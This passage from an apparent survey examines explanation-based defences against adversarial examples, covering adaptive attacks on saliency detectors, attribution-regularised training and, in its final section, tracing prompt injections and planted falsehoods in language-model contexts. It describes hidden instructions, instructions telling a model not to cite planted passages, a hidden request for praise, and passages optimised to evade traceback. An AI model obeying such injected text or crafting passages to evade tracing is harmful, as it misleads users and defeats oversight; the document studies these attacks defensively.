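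Adding a different kind of detector, Feature Squeezing, gave mixed results. One of its filters initially caught about 99% of the attacks on MASK and RTS. After Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to Feature Squeezing, that filter caught 17% of the attacks on MASK and 3% of those on RTS, and the maps remained almost as convincing as before. Another filter still caught 52% of the adapted attacks on MASK.

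They also retrained RTS on ADV² examples, after which the attack no longer produced maps similar to the originals. This remedy applies only to explainers that are themselves trained, and an attacker could try to adapt to the retrained explainer.

### Adaptive tests of ExAD and PASA

ExAD combines several explainers, much as Zhang and colleagues suggested. Vardhan and colleagues tested the version trained on adversarial examples against an attacker who made one explainer's map look normal for the wrong class. The detector for the targeted explainer usually failed, but the detectors for the other four often caught the attack. Averaged over three data sets, ExAD's detection rate ranged from 88.6% for attacks on pattern attribution to 99.7% for attacks on integrated gradients.

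The five explainers tended to fail in two groups. One was LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution, and the other was integrated gradients and gradient times input. For example, when the attack targeted LRP, the detector based on guided backpropagation caught only 17.8% of the images. An attacker may therefore need to fool two families of explainers rather than five independent ones.

Vardhan and colleagues tried to attack all five explainers together, but the maps hardly moved towards their targets and the computer often ran out of memory. They suggest this was partly because each explainer needed different attack settings. They conclude that such an attack is very difficult, and they list the lack of a successful joint attack as a limitation of their evaluation. The failure may mean that ExAD is robust, or only that this attack was badly tuned.

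For PASA, Bhusal and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet with a budget of 0.1, about three times the typical one. They tried to make each adversarial image resemble its original in its integrated-gradients map, its raw class scores or both:

| What the attack targeted besides the classifier | PASA's AUC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.065 seconds |
| Class scores | 0.76 | 0.32 seconds |
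| Integrated-gradients map | 0.75 | 26.21 seconds |
| Both | 0.69 | 28.33 seconds |

All the attacks fooled the classifier every time. Bhusal and colleagues consider an AUC of 0.69 competitive, and point out that the map attack achieved an overlap of only 43% with the original maps. They argue that PASA can use the remaining difference between the maps. But PASA measures how much the map and class scores change when it adds noise, without access to the original map. None of these attacks directly targeted that change, and one that did might lower the AUC further.

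Bhusal and colleagues don't report how many of these attacks PASA would catch at a fixed false-positive rate. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports such figures for a different detector under adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, that detector had an AUC of 0.79 and caught 39% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate and 22% at 1%.

Bhusal and colleagues ran the other detectors on the images from their combined attack, and PASA had the highest AUC. MagNet's AUC, for example, fell from 0.91 to 0.51, although the attack did not target it. These results are evidence that the attack transfers, but ranking the detectors fairly would require a separate adaptive attack on each.

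### Is a slower attack protection?

The combined attack on PASA took 28 seconds per image, more than 400 times as long as the ordinary attack, but an attacker could still make 1,000 images in about eight hours. The attack on class scores alone took only about five times as long as the ordinary attack and reduced the AUC almost as much as the map attack. An attacker who can accept a slightly higher risk of detection may therefore not need to imitate the map, which takes most of the time.

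The defender also has to spend computing time on every input, while the attacker spends it only on the adversarial ones. PASA takes about 0.016 seconds per image. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, checking all 10,000 takes about 156 seconds, more than five times as long as the attack took.

Attacking ExAD takes more computation, 49 to 510 seconds per image depending on the targeted explainer. But ExAD still missed 11% of the attacks on pattern attribution. If repeated attempts were independent, an attacker would need about nine attempts on average, or roughly ten minutes of computation, to get one image past it.

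*Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) studies single perturbations that can mislead both the classifier and the explainer on many different inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the whole search for each input.

Time does matter to an attacker who needs thousands of new inputs an hour or has to respond to a live system within seconds. Against most other attackers, a defence would protect better if evading it made the attack less effective or more visible. PASA's tests show little of either effect. The success rate stayed at 100%, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.6 to between 2.7 and 2.8. *SpaNN* (2025), which uses saliency to detect adversarial patches, is more encouraging, because patches adapted to evade it became less effective at fooling the model. The same patches also got past several other detectors, including two whose own adaptive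 tests had given much better results.

### The wider record

Those two detectors are not unusual. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to test them adaptively. They found no single strategy that worked against all thirteen, and each defence needed its own carefully tuned attack. A designer's failed attack is therefore weak evidence of security, and this is a reason to be cautious about ExAD's joint test. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, report reducing the detection rate of four more detectors to 0%.

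Attacks often fail because a defence makes gradients hard to use, even though the adversarial examples still exist. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cites Athalye and colleagues' finding that seven of nine defences from one conference depended on this effect and broke under tailored attacks. Some recent successes may also depend on it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), adaptive attacks easily bypassed a defence called SAC but had little effect on another, PAD. The paper attributes PAD's resistance partly to a complex component that makes gradient-based attacks hard to optimise, so a better attack might still succeed.

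There is also a theoretical reason to doubt very high detection rates. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. In the ideal case, the detector accepts every normal image and flags every image within ε of it that the model gets wrong. To classify an image altered by at most ε/2, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, then returns the model's label for that image. At least one such image exists, because the original is in that range. Any accepted image in the range is within ε of the original, so the model must classify it correctly.

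The search would take far too long in practice, but it can be used to check published results. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. This makes the claims much less plausible than the detection rates alone would suggest, though it doesn't prove them false.

More recent evaluations fit the same pattern. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four standard detectors, based on the classifier's confidence or internal activations, and got past them 97% to 100% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the detectors' AUCs were at most 0.03, meaning they almost always rated attacked images as less suspicious than normal ones. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that its detector, which checks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% when used alone against an attacker with full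 knowledge of it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two evaluations in which defences for language models also failed against adaptive attacks, all eight of those tested in one and all twelve in the other.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far did better by training a second network, a verifier, on attacks designed to fool it. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, attacks with a budget of 8/255 got past the verifier 51% to 57% of the time. Without training on such attacks, it was bypassed 99.8% of the time on CIFAR-10. But the verifier had trained only on L-infinity attacks, and an L2 attack got past it about 95% of the time on two of the three data sets.

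The verifier doesn't use explanations, so its results don't show whether an attribution map would help a detector trained in this way. Tests of newer explanation-based detectors can also leave open whether the detector holds against an attacker who knows it. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) describes tests of its detector with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which in their standard forms target only the classifier.

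## Can explanations be used to train a more robust model?

Developers who train with explanations usually add a penalty to the loss for explanations that are too large, change too much under attack or highlight the wrong parts of an image. An attacker then has to fool the model itself, because there is no separate detector to evade. These methods often make models far more robust than ordinary training does. But most of them also train on attacked images, known as adversarial training, which improves robustness even without explanations. The important comparison is therefore with adversarial training alone.

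### Penalising large gradients

The simplest method penalises the input gradient, which is also the simplest attribution map. Drucker and LeCun proposed it in 1992 to help networks generalise. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence. Training minimises

J(x) + λ · ‖∇J(x)‖₂²,

where J is the usual loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

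For a small change d to the input, the loss changes by about d · ∇J(x), the sum of each value's change times its slope. Hölder's inequality limits this sum. If the attacker's budget is ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε, then to a first approximation

|J(x + d) − J(x)| ≤ ε · ‖∇J(x)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm on the right is the dual of the norm that measures the budget. The dual is the L2 norm for an L2 budget and the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute slopes, for an L-infinity budget. FGSM reaches the L-infinity limit exactly. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the L2 norm, which gives weaker control over L-infinity attacks because the L1 norm can be up to 55 times the L2 norm for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values.

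The bound fails when the loss gradient changes within the budget. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a lead of 10 in raw score, and this lead is linear in the pixels, with absolute slopes that sum to 1,000. The network is so confident that its loss barely depends on the lead, and the L1 norm of the loss gradient is only 0.045. For a budget of 8/255, the bound allows the loss to rise by at most 0.0014, but the attack lowers the lead by 31 and the network chooses the wrong class. A network can therefore satisfy the penalty by becoming very confident instead of robust. A reliable bound needs the largest gradient anywhere within the budget, not only the gradient at x.

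Ross and Doshi-Velez saw the same effect in defensive distillation. On two of their three data sets, the distilled networks' gradients had vanished, so FGSM left the images unchanged. The networks still failed on adversarial images made for other models.

Their own networks, trained on small images of digits and letters, resisted FGSM images made for other networks. They generally did better than adversarially trained networks when perturbations were larger than the 0.3 used in that training. But they seemed vulnerable to FGSM images made for them, and those images also fooled every other network. Some of the changes that fooled their networks made one digit look like another. In a small study, people rated their networks' mistakes as more legitimate than those of other networks.

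FGSM is a weak test by current standards. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how AutoAttack (2020) became a standard test after stronger attacks had broken many early defences. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that they have converged. Two are versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and one, Square Attack, only queries the model, without using gradients.

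Training with a gradient penalty can make a model more robust to adversarial attacks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports an ImageNet classifier trained this way on unaltered images only. Under AutoAttack, it was competitive with the best adversarial training while using 60% of the computation. The same network with ordinary training misclassified every attacked image. However, the penalty favors small gradients whether or not they explain the prediction well.

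### Keeping the attribution map stable

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, applied integrated gradients to the loss, with the original image x as the baseline and the attacked image x′ as the input. Each score φᵢ is then the contribution of one pixel's change to the rise in the loss. By completeness, the scores add up to J(x′) − J(x). Penalising the largest possible total gives

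J(x) + max [J(x′) − J(x)] = max J(x′),

which is exactly what adversarial training minimises. If a single step replaces the integral, a suitable choice of norm and weight turns the method into a gradient penalty.

The new part of the method penalises the absolute scores. If one pixel's change adds 3 to the loss and another's subtracts 2.9, the total is only 0.1, but the absolute scores add up to 5.9. IG-NORM adds a penalty on this absolute total to the ordinary loss, and IG-SUM-NORM adds it to the adversarial training loss. These were the accuracies on attacked images:

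| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 92.5% | 81.4% | 88.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 73.0% | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| Traffic signs | 21.1% | 83.2% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Flowers | 0% | 41.9% | 24.3% | 47.1% |

Adding the attribution penalty to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack on three of the four data sets. Accuracy rose on the fourth, flowers, but the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 136 images, in which case the improvement amounts to seven images. The penalty did make the maps more stable on every data set. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the most important pixels before and after a prediction-preserving manipulation overlapped by 46% with adversarial training alone and by 72% with the penalty added.

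The method might do better if the penalty were easier to minimise. On MNIST, the ordinary loss ended at about 1, but the absolute attributions still totalled 10 to 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives needed for training become unstable in deep networks.

Boopathy and colleagues based their penalty on the bound discussed earlier, which is half the correct class's lead over the target class. If training keeps the change in the maps below that bound for every input within the budget, no attack can succeed. Since the developer doesn't know which class an attacker will target, the penalty covers all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities on the altered image.

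Small changes in the maps do not guarantee a robust model. Dividing every class score by ten makes the changes in the maps ten times smaller, but it also divides the lead by ten, so the same attacks still succeed. The ordinary loss therefore has to keep the leads large while the penalty keeps the maps stable.

Boopathy and colleagues used class activation maps because integrated gradients made training at least four times as slow. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they measured these accuracies under 200-step PGD:

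| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6% |
| Map penalty, correct class only | 6.5% |
| Adversarial training | 17% |
| TRADES | 17% |
| Map penalty, all classes (Int2) | 29% |
| Int2 with adversarial training | 33.5% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output instead of the map. The one-class penalty failed, which is good evidence that the choice of maps matters. The advantage over adversarial training is less certain, because 17% is a weak result for that method. Mądry and colleagues had reached 46% in 2017, although with a different network. The test also used only 200 images and did not include AutoAttack. On MNIST, adversarial training reached 89% accuracy at the budget used in training, slightly better than Int2's 84.5%. When the budget rose from 0.3 to 0.4, adversarial training's accuracy fell to 0%, while Int2 still reached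 38.5%.

### Do readable gradients make a model robust?

Ordinary image classifiers have noisy gradient maps, but in 2019 Tsipras and colleagues reported that adversarially trained networks have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning input gradients that look to people like features of the class. Repeatedly changing a picture along a robust network's gradient for "dog" makes it look like a dog, while doing the same with an ordinary network's gradient adds visual noise.

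*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports the same effect with randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the input. Changing ImageNet photographs by up to 40 in the L2 norm made them resemble the target classes. More noise in the smoothing tended to produce one coherent object rather than scattered features. Aligned gradients are therefore not specific to adversarial training.

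SmoothGrad's average of signed gradients is an exact gradient map of the smoothed model, because the gradient of an averaged output is the average of the gradients. This map may look better than the original model's map because it explains a different, more robust model.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training for alignment without any attacked images. Their loss is

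J(x) + λ · Σ [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x))], summed over all classes c,

where f_c is the score for class c and g_c is the direction in which its gradient should point. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree. It ignores length, so the penalty doesn't reward a small gradient.

Nobody has a correct set of target gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried several substitutes. In the simplest, the target points from the current image towards one arbitrary training image of class c. The best targets came from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. It estimates the direction that makes a noisy image more typical of images in general and the direction that makes it more typical of a particular class. Subtracting the first direction from the second leaves the direction that makes the image look more like class c.

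They tested the networks with AutoAttack. The L2 budget was 0.5, and the L-infinity budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for STL, a collection with only 5,000 training images:

| Data and network | Training | Unaltered images | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Alignment, one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| | Alignment, diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
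| | Adversarial training (L-infinity) | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Alignment, diffusion model | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| | Adversarial training (L-infinity) | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | Alignment, diffusion model | 74.8% | 66.0% | 43.5% |
| | Adversarial training (L-infinity) | 54.9% | 46.3% | 28.3% |

This is the clearest evidence that a constraint on explanations can itself produce robustness. Against L-infinity attacks on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, alignment achieved almost two-thirds of the robustness of adversarial training. A larger λ made the gradients more aligned and the network more robust. The diffusion model may explain part of the success, because it gave the classifier information that adversarial training did not have. However, the version with one image per class did not use the diffusion model and still classified 46.6% of examples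 correctly under the L2 attack.

Alignment also helped when Ganz and colleagues added it to adversarial training, but the gains were smaller. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8% against the L-infinity attacks the model was trained to resist, and from 57.4% to 62.7% against L2 attacks.

However, a readable gradient does not guarantee a robust model. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's finding that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. One way is to add the same function h(x) to every class score. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the predictions don't change and the same attacks still succeed. But each score's gradient changes by ∇h(x), which can be almost any image. Ganz and colleagues' loss makes this method less useful because it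 sets a different target for each class.

### Changes that lead away from real images

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for the link. Real images are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixel values, and the paper treats them as lying on a thin surface, or manifold. A small change to an image can move it along this surface, towards other realistic images, or away from the surface.

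They proved that, for very small random noise, the share of the model's squared response that comes from noise leading off the manifold equals the share of the squared gradient that points off it. If a model has a slope of 3 along the manifold and 1 away from it, both shares are 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. A model that responds little to changes leading away from real images therefore has a gradient that points towards other realistic images, which may be why people can read the gradient.

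Robust training could have this effect even if it penalises all directions equally. A classifier needs some slope along the manifold to distinguish the classes, but slope away from the manifold does not improve accuracy on real images, so the penalty can remove it with little loss of accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues argue this but do not prove it.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. As they strengthened the penalty, the networks became less sensitive to changes off the manifold, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. Alignment, measured by similarity to a diffusion model's gradients, peaked at an intermediate penalty strength. More robust networks therefore don't always have more readable gradients.

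The theorem concerns proportions, so it can't show that a model is safe. Slopes of 300 and 100 give the same 10% as slopes of 3 and 1, but they make the model a hundred times as sensitive. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) found that robust networks are still far from seeing as people do. It compared the main directions of variation in natural images with those among the inputs that a network recognises. The match was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better than chance for the most robust ones.

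Aligned gradients may also make private data easier to recover. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that more robust models generally gave attackers more recognisable gradients for reconstructing training images.

### Using LIME to choose what to suppress

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use explanations to decide which features a network should rely on less. Their method marks a feature as spurious if it meets any of three conditions:

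- LIME gives it a high score that a reference network, a well-trained ResNet-50, does not support.
- The output has a steep slope for it, again without support from the reference network.
- Its LIME score varies a lot when the input changes slightly.

The method masks these features and retrains the network with the loss

J(x) + α · J(x_adv) + λ · (mean squared slope of the spurious features),

where x_adv is an FGSM example. It then recomputes the LIME scores and repeats the process.

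On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 71.4% under PGD with a budget of 0.01, and from 22.0% to 50.1% under FGSM with a budget of 0.03. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 42.0%. But the loss includes adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with adversarial training alone. The paper mentions ablation studies, which would remove one component at a time, but gives no results from them. It is therefore unclear from these numbers how much of the gain comes from LIME. The PGD budget of 0.01 is also less than a third of the usual 8/255, and Wang and colleagues did not test the method with AutoAttack.

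Some other results are hard to explain. On CIFAR-10 images degraded by noise, blur or weather effects, the refined network averaged 82.5% under FGSM at a budget of 0.03, far above its 50.1% on clean images, even though clean images should be easier. On foggy images, its accuracy under FGSM stayed between 57% and 58% as the budget tripled, while PGD reduced it to 2%. An attack that doesn't improve with a larger budget is a known sign that gradients have become misleading.

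Wang and colleagues also derive a minimum distance that an attacker must move an input to change its class:

distance ≥ min over rivals j of (f_y − f_j) / ‖∇f_y without the spurious features‖_q.

This formula can greatly overstate the safe distance. It leaves out the slopes of the suppressed features, which the derivation assumes only to be small, and many small slopes can add up. Suppose the correct class leads by 2, the absolute slopes of the remaining features total 10, and 3,000 suppressed features have slopes of 0.01 each. The formula gives a safe L-infinity distance of 2/10 = 0.2. Including the suppressed features reduces it to 2/40 = 0.05.

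The formula also leaves out the gradient of the rival class, which appears earlier in the derivation. If the rival's score has equal and opposite slopes, the lead shrinks twice as fast and the true distance is 0.025, less than the typical budget of 8/255. The derivation also assumes constant slopes, so even a corrected formula would only approximate the distance for a deep network.

The calculation uses the LIME scores only to select features. Suppressing more features always increases the supposed safe distance, and marking every feature as spurious would make it infinite. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer LIME to any other way of selecting features.

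### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine adversarial training with a penalty for highlighting the wrong places. Their method, EGAT, minimises the ordinary loss plus three weighted terms:

- **Adversarial term:** the change in the output probabilities under a PGD attack, plus 0.2 times the change in the Grad-CAM map.
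- **Alignment term:** the difference between the Grad-CAM map and a guide map of where the network should look.
- **Regularisation term:** the loss on blends of two images from the same class, plus penalties for maps that blend badly or highlight too much.

The guide map is a greyscale copy of the image, so people don't have to mark the objects. But brightness is a crude measure of importance. If the image shows a black dog on snow, the alignment term would reward a map that highlights the snow.

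The theory behind EGAT addresses the main weakness of gradient penalties. If κ limits how fast the gradient can change, then

‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖d‖ + (κ/2) · ‖d‖².

An input gradient that is small and changes slowly guarantees a stable output. But EGAT stabilises Grad-CAM maps, which describe a late layer of the network, and stabilising them doesn't necessarily limit how fast the input gradient changes.

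Chen and colleagues tested EGAT on four collections of everyday photographs and on wildlife pictures from four camera locations. These were the accuracies under ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.02:

| Data | Ordinary training | EGAT without the alignment term | Full EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| LabelMe | 4.2% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| SUN09 | 7.0% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
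| Location 38 | 9.8% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| Location 43 | 16.4% | 49.6% | 48.3% |
| Location 46 | 3.6% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| Location 100 | 12.1% | 62.4% | 55.3% |
| Average | 13.1% | 58.1% | 56.5% |

The alignment term slightly reduces average robustness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers who don't need explanations might reasonably leave it out. The version without it still penalises changes in the Grad-CAM map, so the table doesn't show what adversarial training would achieve without any explanation terms. They compared EGAT with seven other methods, but not with ordinary PGD training or TRADES. The attacks they tried also included FGSM, a momentum-based attack and one that uses a diffusion model, but not AutoAttack.

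The alignment term did not consistently improve the explanations either. One measure is how far the correct class's probability falls when the highlighted region is removed, and full EGAT did better on it than the version without alignment on only four of the eight data sets. Another measure is how much of that probability remains when only the highlighted region is kept, and full EGAT did worse on it on six of the eight.

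Better guide maps improved accuracy on unaltered images from unfamiliar collections, which is a different problem from resisting adversarial examples. When Chen and colleagues replaced the greyscale copies with guide maps marked by people, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 and from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007.

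## Can attribution find malicious text given to a language model?

Removal methods suit text better than images, because deleting a word or passage usually leaves something readable. Attackers also have to add, delete or replace particular words or characters, rather than spread tiny changes over the entire text, so an attribution method has specific edits to find.

### Watching a text classifier react

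Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built a detector for attacks that replace words with near-synonyms. It hides each word in turn and computes

WDR(i) = f_y(x₋ᵢ) − max f_c(x₋ᵢ), over all classes c other than y,

where y is the class predicted for the full text, f_c is the raw score for class c, and x₋ᵢ is the text without word i. The WDR ("word-level differential reaction") is the lead that the predicted class keeps when word i is hidden. If it is negative, hiding the word changes the prediction.

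In one example, a classifier correctly rated a film review as negative. An attack then replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", and the classifier rated the review as positive:

| Hidden word | Lead of "negative" in the original | Lead of "positive" after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst", now "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick", now "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |

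Hiding either replacement restores the correct rating. The attack didn't change "absolutely", but hiding that word removes most of the lead in the altered review and almost none in the original. This fits the earlier account that weak attacks leave an input in an unstable region near a decision boundary.

The detector sorts a text's WDR scores and passes them to a set of small decision trees, which Mosca and colleagues trained on 1,500 normal and 1,500 altered reviews. It caught 95.2% of altered reviews but also flagged 10.5% of normal ones. A lower threshold raised these rates to 98.4% and 17.7%. Its F1 score was higher than that of the best earlier detector, which relies on word frequency, in 22 of 28 combinations of model, data set and attack. Its F1 fell to 69–76% on short reviews, where the correct rating may also depend on one or two words.

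Mosca and colleagues left attacks designed to evade the detector for future work. They expect that new attacks might avoid relying on a few influential words. For example, an attacker could replace more words than necessary, so that the wrong label survives when any one of them is hidden. The detector could then miss the attack for the same reason leave-one-out misses redundant features.

### From a wrong answer back to its source

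A language model may read hundreds of passages before it answers a question. This text, called its context, often includes documents that a search system has retrieved. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. In a knowledge corruption attack, someone plants false information in the database that the search system uses.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) defines context traceback as finding the passages in the context that contributed most to a given output. Passages take the place of pixels or words, and v(S) is the probability that the model would generate the same output from only the passages in S. Bad outputs can also come from text that wasn't written by an attacker, as when Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the context included a joke from Reddit.

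Traceback starts from an output already known to be wrong, for example because a user complained or a fact-checking system flagged it, so it is forensic work rather than detection. If an investigator asks for five passages, the method returns five even when none is malicious. If the answer is correct, the five would probably be the passages that support it. The accuracy figures below come from attacks on the context that led to a known wrong answer, so they can't be compared with detectors' true-positive rates.

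If five planted passages can each cause the wrong answer, leave-one-out gives all of them low scores, because removing one leaves the other four. Measuring how likely the output is when the model sees only one passage avoids this problem, but misses passages that only work together. For example, it takes both "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" to show that Alice is taller than Charlie. Shapley values can handle both cases, but estimating them for hundreds of passages is slow.

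### Searching by groups

TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of passages and discarding the least important groups. Suppose the context has 200 passages and the investigator wants the top five. TracLLM first divides the passages into eight groups of 25, scores them and keeps the five highest-scoring groups. It then splits each of these in half, scores the ten new groups and keeps five, and repeats this until each remaining group is a single passage. This takes six rounds and at most 58 group scores. With 20 random orders per round, a Shapley estimate needs about 1,160 queries instead of 4,000, and the later queries are shorter because most of the passages have been discarded.

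Wang and colleagues also changed the Shapley estimate. In the example about heights, each fact raises the probability of the answer only if the other is already present, so averaging over both orders halves its score. TracLLM instead averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions. It also computes leave-one-out and single-passage scores, and uses the highest of the three scores. These no longer add up to the model's output, but traceback requires only a ranking.

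With exact Shapley values, the search provably finds all the responsible passages in two ideal cases, provided the investigator requests at least as many passages as there are responsible ones. In the first case, the output appears only if all of these passages are present, and in the second, any one of them is enough. The proof doesn't cover mixtures, such as an answer that requires either two particular passages together or a third one alone.

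### Using the model's attention

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these queries by using attention weights. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each layer, the model computes weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A simple traceback method averages the weights between every token in a passage and every token in the answer.

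This average has two problems. Much of the attention goes to a few tokens, such as full stops, and the weights on the rest are noisy. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest-weighted tokens in each passage. The other problem is that passages supporting the same answer compete for attention, because the weights are shares of a fixed total:

weight of token j = exp(βⱼ) / Σ exp(βᵢ),

where βⱼ measures how well token j matches what the model is looking for. If a planted token has exp(β) = 8 and the rest of the context totals 2, the token gets 80% of the attention. If there are five such tokens, each gets only 8/42, or 19%.

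AttnTrace reduces this competition by averaging the calculation over 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages. If a selection contains two of the five planted tokens and 40% of the other text, each planted token gets 8/16.8, or 48%. The weights of ordinary tokens in that selection rise in the same proportion, so this arithmetic alone doesn't explain why planted passages should stand out more. The support for the method comes from experiments, in which Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they used the whole context every time.

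The table below compares the methods on two tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. In the first, documents averaging about 11,000 words contained the same malicious instruction in five places. In the second, a search system retrieved 50 passages for each question from a database with five planted falsehoods. Each method returned five passages, and precision is the share of those that were malicious.

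| Method | Injected instructions: precision | Time | Planted falsehoods: precision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192 s | 27% | 27 s |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 random orders | 68% | 456 s | 75% | 146 s |
| Shapley, 20 random orders | 95% | 1,876 s | 78% | 282 s |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 4 s | 77% | 2 s |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 s | 80% | 135 s |
| Average attention | 77% | 2 s | 75% | 1 s |
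| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 s | 95% | 8 s |

Testing each passage alone was as precise as TracLLM on injected instructions and took about a hundredth of the time. But the tests favoured this simpler method, because each planted passage could usually cause the wrong answer by itself. When two malicious passages were both needed to cause the wrong answer, testing them separately found only 14% of the passages with injected instructions and 36% of those with false information. TracLLM found 95% and 91%, and AttnTrace found 98% and 99% in a similar test.

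Asking the model to cite its sources takes even less computation, but an attacker can interfere with the citations. GPT-4o cited the planted falsehoods with 88% precision, compared with 80% for TracLLM on the same questions. When the planted passages also included instructions not to cite them, GPT-4o's precision fell to 55%.

AttnTrace needs the model's internal weights, which users of a commercial model don't have, so Wang and colleagues ran Llama on the context and the commercial model's answer. With three injected instructions per document, they found 92% of the malicious passages behind wrong answers from GPT-5. Deleting the five highest-ranked passages reduced the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. The same passages evidently influenced both models in these tests, although Llama's attention can't faithfully record what GPT-5 computed.

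In a more realistic case, GPT-4o-mini wrote a favourable review of an online paper that contained a hidden request for praise. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to search the paper's 18,350 words, and the segment it ranked highest contained the request.

*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the search further, to a range of characters. Its system records where each retrieved passage appeared in the prompt. If the model gives a wrong answer, the system can mask the passages one at a time, rerunning the model each time, to find the one most responsible. It then locates the responsible span within that passage and masks it. If the attack still works, the system repeats the search. Even with the span masked, the model may not answer correctly.

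### Can traceback help a detector?

Traceback can select passages for a separate detector to check. DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, wrongly flagged every normal document in one test, probably because its training had not included long contexts. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false-positive rate fell to 6%, and it missed 0% to 21% of successful attacks, depending on the attack type.

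This arrangement requires a traceback for every answer, including the correct ones. AttnTrace takes about 10 to 20 seconds per traceback, which may be acceptable for checking documents overnight but is too slow for an assistant that has to act within a second or two. Wang and colleagues suggest processing the 30 selections in parallel, at about one second each, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

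### Attackers who expect an investigation

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about AttnTrace. They optimised a malicious passage both to produce a chosen wrong answer and to receive little attention from the model. To make evasion easier, they limited AttnTrace to the attention weights from one layer. The attack produced the wrong answer 94% to 98% of the time, but AttnTrace always ranked the malicious passage first. The passage did not evade AttnTrace even when they optimised it only for low attention.

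This result is encouraging, but the designers ran the test themselves, with one optimisation method and one malicious passage per context. A different optimisation method might find passages that influence the answer less directly.

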